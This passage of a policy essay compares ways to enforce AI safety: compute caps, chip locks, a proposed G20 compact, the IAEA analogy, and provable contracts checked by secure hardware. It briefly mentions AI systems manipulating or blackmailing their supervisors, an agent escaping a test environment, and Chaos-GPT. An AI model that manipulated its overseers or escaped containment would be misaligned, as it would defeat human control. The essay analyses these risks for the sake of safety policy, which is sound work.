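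Their plan combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and controls on chip production and exports. They compare it to income tax, where legislators set the rates, employers deduct the tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. A chip that enforces its built-in limit works like the deduction, and a data centre inspection works like the audit.

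Aguirre's caps would be standing limits rather than a temporary halt. The total computation that goes into any model's output, including the model's training, could not exceed 10^27 operations, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations a second.

Unlike a pause in training, the speed limit covers finished models. But it is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, so it would not affect a thief running a stolen model on 16 chips. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and he concedes that the caps would have to be quite low to stop less extreme but still dangerous systems. He would control those systems through licences and strict liability.

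Like the thresholds in existing laws, both limits would go out of date. At Epoch's rate of improvement, a capability that now needs ten times the computing Aguirre's cap allows will fit under the cap in about 15 months. Each time regulators lowered a limit, the controls would cover more ordinary computing. Aguirre acknowledges this and presents the caps as a way to gain time.

The pause button needs several things that don't exist, including tamper-proof limits on AI chips, a worldwide chip registry and an agreement on production. Aguirre's plan needs less new hardware. He thinks current chips could support a first version and only a handful of companies would have to cooperate. That may be true for operators who want to comply, but current chips are not secure against a state willing to take them apart. The plan also lacks an agreed method for counting operations. Above all, it requires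 the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

### The Manchester Compact

Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

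1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are principles, and they include no limit on computation, no inspection of states and no penalty. The third comes closest to verification, but it applies to companies, and a treaty would also have to deal with governments that hide what their companies are doing. The fourth is hard to reconcile with published weights, which the announcement does not mention. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and these may be more specific.

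AISI has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). States could therefore agree to the first guardrail without anyone being able to certify that a developer meets it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home. This order is understandable because a British law would have limited reach over American and Chinese developers, but Britain will be asking other countries for commitments it has not yet put into law itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the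 United States and China on board. An agreement would leave out the strongest closed models if the United States stayed out, and the strongest open ones if China did.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Many proposals for an AI treaty take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency keeps accounts of each country's nuclear material, checks them through routine inspections, and monitors sites with seals and cameras. It can ask for a special inspection if it doesn't have enough information. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but other states decide on any punishment.

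Several parts of the nuclear non-proliferation system would suit AI. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make, so inspectors can count them. Aguirre adds that chips are easier to control in one respect, because manufacturers can build locks into them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer chips, or the use of frontier models, to countries that accept inspections.

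The comparison with nuclear material fails because forbidden AI training leaves less physical evidence. Uranium fuel for most nuclear power stations is about 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons material is about 90%. Instruments can measure the difference, and inspectors can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and find particles that reveal past enrichment long after the work has stopped. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. Power use and network traffic may offer clues while the job is running, but once it ends, the operator can copy the model to a pocket-sized drive and clear the chip's memory, leaving the chip looking exactly as it did before.

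AI inspectors would have to install recording devices before a violation took place, because they would have no physical test for what the chips had done. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, may still find physical evidence of nuclear activity when they arrive late. At an unmonitored data centre, AI inspectors who arrived after a training run could count the chips and question the staff.

Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable quantity to look for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount a state might need to make a bomb, and can safely pay less attention to much smaller amounts. A similar threshold for AI would become outdated. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold each year, a treaty that starts by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips would have to monitor clusters of fewer than 50 chips three years later.

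## How these mechanisms and provable safety depend on each other

Chip locks, licences and treaties can enforce a rule, but somebody has to supply it. Researchers working on provable safety may one day have an exact rule but no way to oblige anyone to follow it.

### Provable safety needs enforcement

The case for enforcement assumes that unsafe designs remain available after someone invents a safe one, that some people will choose them, and that other people will suffer the harm. The model weights already published establish the first assumption. The second is nearly as certain, because proving safety takes work and rules out some behaviour, so a developer who skips it can often sell a more capable product sooner. Some users also want the unsafe version. *Provably safe systems* describes how an anonymous hacker turned an early open-source model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying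 humanity. The model was far too weak to do so, but a safety proof for a different model would not have restrained it.

If 99 of 100 laboratories adopt a provably safe design, the hundredth is still as dangerous as before, and it may gain the customers the others turn away.

The best objection to needing these controls is that defenders can use proofs too. If banks, browsers and power grids ran software with proven security, an unsafe AI would have fewer targets, and many kinds of hacking would fail. Someone would still need to stop that AI from running, because nobody can verify that an immune system will resist a new virus or that a person will see through a skilled fraudster.

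Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally hoped that agreement would make much enforcement unnecessary. In 2024, its Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which check what the AI produces against a mathematical specification. Ammann, who directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that a timely international consensus has become less likely, and that the value of a proof depends on how many parties are willing to act on it.

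### Enforcement needs a criterion

Officials who enforce a safety rule have to separate permitted systems from forbidden ones. Without a written test, they decide case by case, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June. Companies then can't predict the decision, and outsiders can't tell whether it was sound or a favour.

Russell defended licensing in 2023 by pointing out that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. The comparison fails in an instructive way, because AI developers have no equivalent of a food inspector's thermometer for most of the dangers that worry legislators. An inspector can measure the temperature of a refrigerator, and the owner can buy the same thermometer and check it beforehand.

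However, law often works without exact criteria. Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for well over a century, and their decisions have gradually defined what it requires. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market without any rule about birth defects. Exact rules also make evasion easier, since a developer facing a threshold of 10^26 operations can stop training just below it.

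Enforcement therefore needs a criterion that different officials would apply in roughly the same way, which is much less demanding than a proof of safety. Russell's basic requirements, such as a ban on systems that replicate themselves, are criteria of this kind. He called them necessary but not sufficient, so officials could use them to reject a system but not to conclude that a system that meets them is safe. A proof could support that conclusion, but only for properties that people have managed to specify.

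### How a provable contract works

A provable contract puts the criterion and its enforcement in the same device. The idea comes from smart contracts, which are programs that make payments automatically on a blockchain such as Ethereum. The author of a smart contract has to specify what it will do in every situation. A provable contract, as Omohundro describes it, only sets limits, and the AI chooses what to do within them:

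1. People write the limits in a formal language such as Lean and load them into a checker on secure hardware.
2. The AI proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action stays within the limits.
3. The checker verifies the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the checker carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens.

The checker has to control the motor, valve or network connection directly, so that the AI can act only through the checker. Even an operator who wanted to break the rule then could not, whatever the penalty. *Provably safe systems* compares such limits to the laws of physics.

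Omohundro prefers this to having people approve each action, because people are too slow to supervise advanced AI and an AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. People would instead set the limits in advance. Contracts could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that a secret design satisfies a rule without revealing it.

### A DNA synthesiser that requires a proof

A DNA synthesiser makes physical DNA from a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Suppose its contract forbids any order in which 50 consecutive letters match a sequence on an official list of dangerous organisms. A laboratory's AI orders a gene 3,000 letters long and attaches a proof that none of its 2,951 overlapping 50-letter stretches is on the list. The machine checks the proof and makes the DNA. If one stretch were on the list, no valid proof could exist, and the machine would not start even if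 the AI had persuaded everyone in the laboratory that the order was harmless.

The machine would rarely block a harmless order by coincidence, because there are about 10^30 possible stretches of 50 letters. It would more often block one because harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones.

For a rule this simple, a proof adds little, since the machine could itself compare the order with the list. Proofs are more useful when a direct check would take too long. For example, a stricter rule might forbid a set of 20 fragments if at least one way of joining them would produce a listed sequence. The fragments can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, too many to try one by one, but an AI might find a short argument that covers them all.

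Under either rule, the proof covers only the letters of a sequence and a list of dangerous sequences. It does not show that the list is complete, so a dangerous sequence that no biologist has listed would pass with a valid proof. It also doesn't show that the machine made what the customer ordered. That depends on the machine's sensors and its resistance to tampering, both of which *Provably safe systems* lists as unsolved problems. Synthesisers sold before the rule would have no checker. A rule about harm to people would cover more, but nobody has the biological knowledge to write one.

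Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wrote the paper, want attackers to face several such barriers. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre's chips, the chip factory, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety. If each of these five barriers independently stopped 80% of attempts, only about 1 in 3,000 would succeed. But the design software and the synthesiser would probably check for dangerous viruses against the same list, so a virus missing from it would get past both. A drone's contract could limit where it flies, but the drone would need another sensor to detect what it was carrying.

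### Whether proofs can replace an authority

Russell wanted chips to move from checking signatures to checking proofs because proofs would avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities". Under a signature system, a start-up that officials dislike may be unable to run its software anywhere. With proofs, it wouldn't need anyone's approval, because every chip would apply the same test. This would be fairer, but somebody would still have to decide what must be proved about the software.

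*Provably safe systems* proposes that society agree on the standards, as it does for medicines, and that hardware enforce them automatically. Omohundro suggests that organisations such as NIST, the American standards agency, could write contracts for security and correctness. Neither proposal explains how to settle disagreements. Suppose three groups would accept annual chances of catastrophe of at most 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. Averaging these limits gives about 1 in 30,000, taking the median gives 1 in a million, and giving every group a veto gives 1 in 100 million. A proof could show that a system meets any of these limits, but it couldn't determine which one the law should adopt.

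ARIA has asked social scientists for proposals on how people with different attitudes to risk could deliberate or bargain over specifications. Ammann expects this to matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs, because what people have to take on trust will then mostly be the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

People also need a way to change the rules. For this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable meta-contracts, which limit how people may create or alter other contracts. A meta-contract might define a voting procedure or require every contract to obey local law, and at the highest level it might encode basic human values. For the DNA list, a meta-contract could let any five of seven national health agencies add a sequence but require six to remove one. Each synthesiser would accept a new list only with proof that enough agencies had voted for it, so neither the manufacturer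 nor a single government could delete an entry on its own.

The seven agencies would still be an authority, and somebody would have to choose them and set the number of votes. Another meta-contract could govern that choice, but people would then have to agree on who writes it. Eventually they have to settle the matter through ordinary politics, as they do when they adopt a constitution.

An authority is most clearly needed when a rule turns out to be wrong. If the DNA list omits a dangerous virus, synthesisers will keep making it until the agencies vote to add it, and nobody will have broken the rule. If the list is too strict, a hospital might be unable to make part of a listed virus for a vaccine during an outbreak. Even an official who agreed with the hospital couldn't help unless the contract allowed exceptions.

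An emergency override would solve both problems, but whoever held it would have the discretion that proofs were supposed to remove. *Provably safe systems* itself proposes a form of expiring chip licence that would let a regulatory agency shut down every system that depended on the licence.

Proofs would therefore change what the authorities decide more than they would replace the authorities. Officials would set general rules instead of judging each product. This is an improvement if the rules are public, because secretly favouring one company becomes harder.

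### Whether a duty to prove safety is a ban

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will not cause serious harm. A law that required such a proof before release would therefore, in effect, ban the release of all large language models.

Russell's response to providers who cannot show that their systems meet safety criteria was "If that's not possible, so be it." Similarly, a drug company can't demand a lower standard just because its product fails the existing one. However, Russell was defending safety criteria in general, and wanted governments to require provably safe AI only after researchers had developed it.

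Tegmark and Omohundro make a more ambitious argument for proofs, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that any statement true in every situation a set of assumptions allows can be proved from those assumptions. So if a safety property has no proof, some allowed situation violates it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that situation. But this argument applies only when no proof exists, not when one exists but hasn't been found. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was true but went unproved for more than 350 years. The dangerous situation might also be extremely unlikely, or possible only in a deliberately pessimistic model. The lack of a known proof is a reason for caution but does not show that a system has a flaw.

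A ban could also be very expensive. Russell estimated that general-purpose AI could raise living standards worldwide, a gain with a present value of about $14 quadrillion. If the benefits would continue indefinitely and the discount rate is 5% a year, a one-year delay costs about $670 trillion, or nearly 5% of the total. A permanent catastrophe would lose all of it. On these assumptions, a one-year ban is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 5 percentage points. A ten-year ban would have to reduce it by 39 points. At a discount rate of 1%, these thresholds fall to about 1 and 9 points.

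The $14 quadrillion cancels out, so the result depends on how long the ban lasts, how much it reduces the risk and how much people care about the future. A ban would be easier to justify if the calculation included lives lost in a catastrophe, and harder if it included people whom AI could have cured during the delay. A ban could well be worthwhile if researchers were two years from a proof, but it would never end if no proof is possible. It would also reduce the risk much less if developers in other countries carried on, so the case for a ban depends on enforcement abroad.

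*Provably safe systems* predicts that a legal duty to prove safety would encourage investment in proofs, just as drug companies pay for clinical trials because regulators require them. That is plausible where a proof seems achievable, but a company that thinks a proof is impossible has more reason to lobby against the law or move abroad. Legislators could start with narrower duties, such as proving that an AI controlling a dam can't open the gates beyond a set limit. If they want a moratorium on general-purpose models, they should call it one, so that the public can debate how long it should last and what would end it.

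### Verified parts of unverified systems

Engineers can verify the software around a model without proving anything about the model. Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA funded formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, SoTA Letters, 2026) gives this example and explains that the method did not spread because it took too much labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900.

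This work takes much less effort with AI. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 the developers of Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. They also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

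Three kinds of component seem especially useful for controlling AI:

- Proof checkers. A bug in one could make a chip accept an invalid proof. Ammann lists them among the most valuable targets for verification, and Lean already has a verified checker.
- Chip firmware. Its main duty is fairly easy to specify: never start a program whose signature is invalid. A single mistake could unlock every chip of the same design.
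- Software that contains AI agents. Engineers could prove that data leaves a test environment only through listed connections. This might have prevented an escape like the one before the Hugging Face attack, unless the agents could misuse a connection on the list.

Verified software can also compensate for some hardware faults, though this doesn't make the model itself safe. Omohundro suggests that AI could write programs that provably avoid the memory access patterns used in Rowhammer attacks.

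Investors have begun to fund such work. Sequent, a London start-up, raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). A larger company, &Truth, raised $70 million for AI-built proofs about code (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*). In November the software company AdaCore and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced that they would work together on Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*).

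### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA has moved its £59 million programme in the same direction. It originally planned to give £18 million to a new organisation that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper system, but it cancelled this and put the money into an open-source toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities without specialised development.

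The agency also dropped the planned second phase of trials in areas such as energy networks, which were meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says rapid progress disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers much less protection when people can download a similar model without one.

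ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity and is funding eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further £20 million call is open and would fund three to six teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and independent attackers test what they build. These tests sensibly add to the proofs, because an attacker may find that an assumption is false even when the proof based on it is valid.

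The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its new aims don't depend on an international agreement, because a water company can install a verified firewall whatever other countries do. But the firewall will protect only the companies that install it, and Ammann still lists getting verified software into everyday use as one of the programme's unsolved problems.
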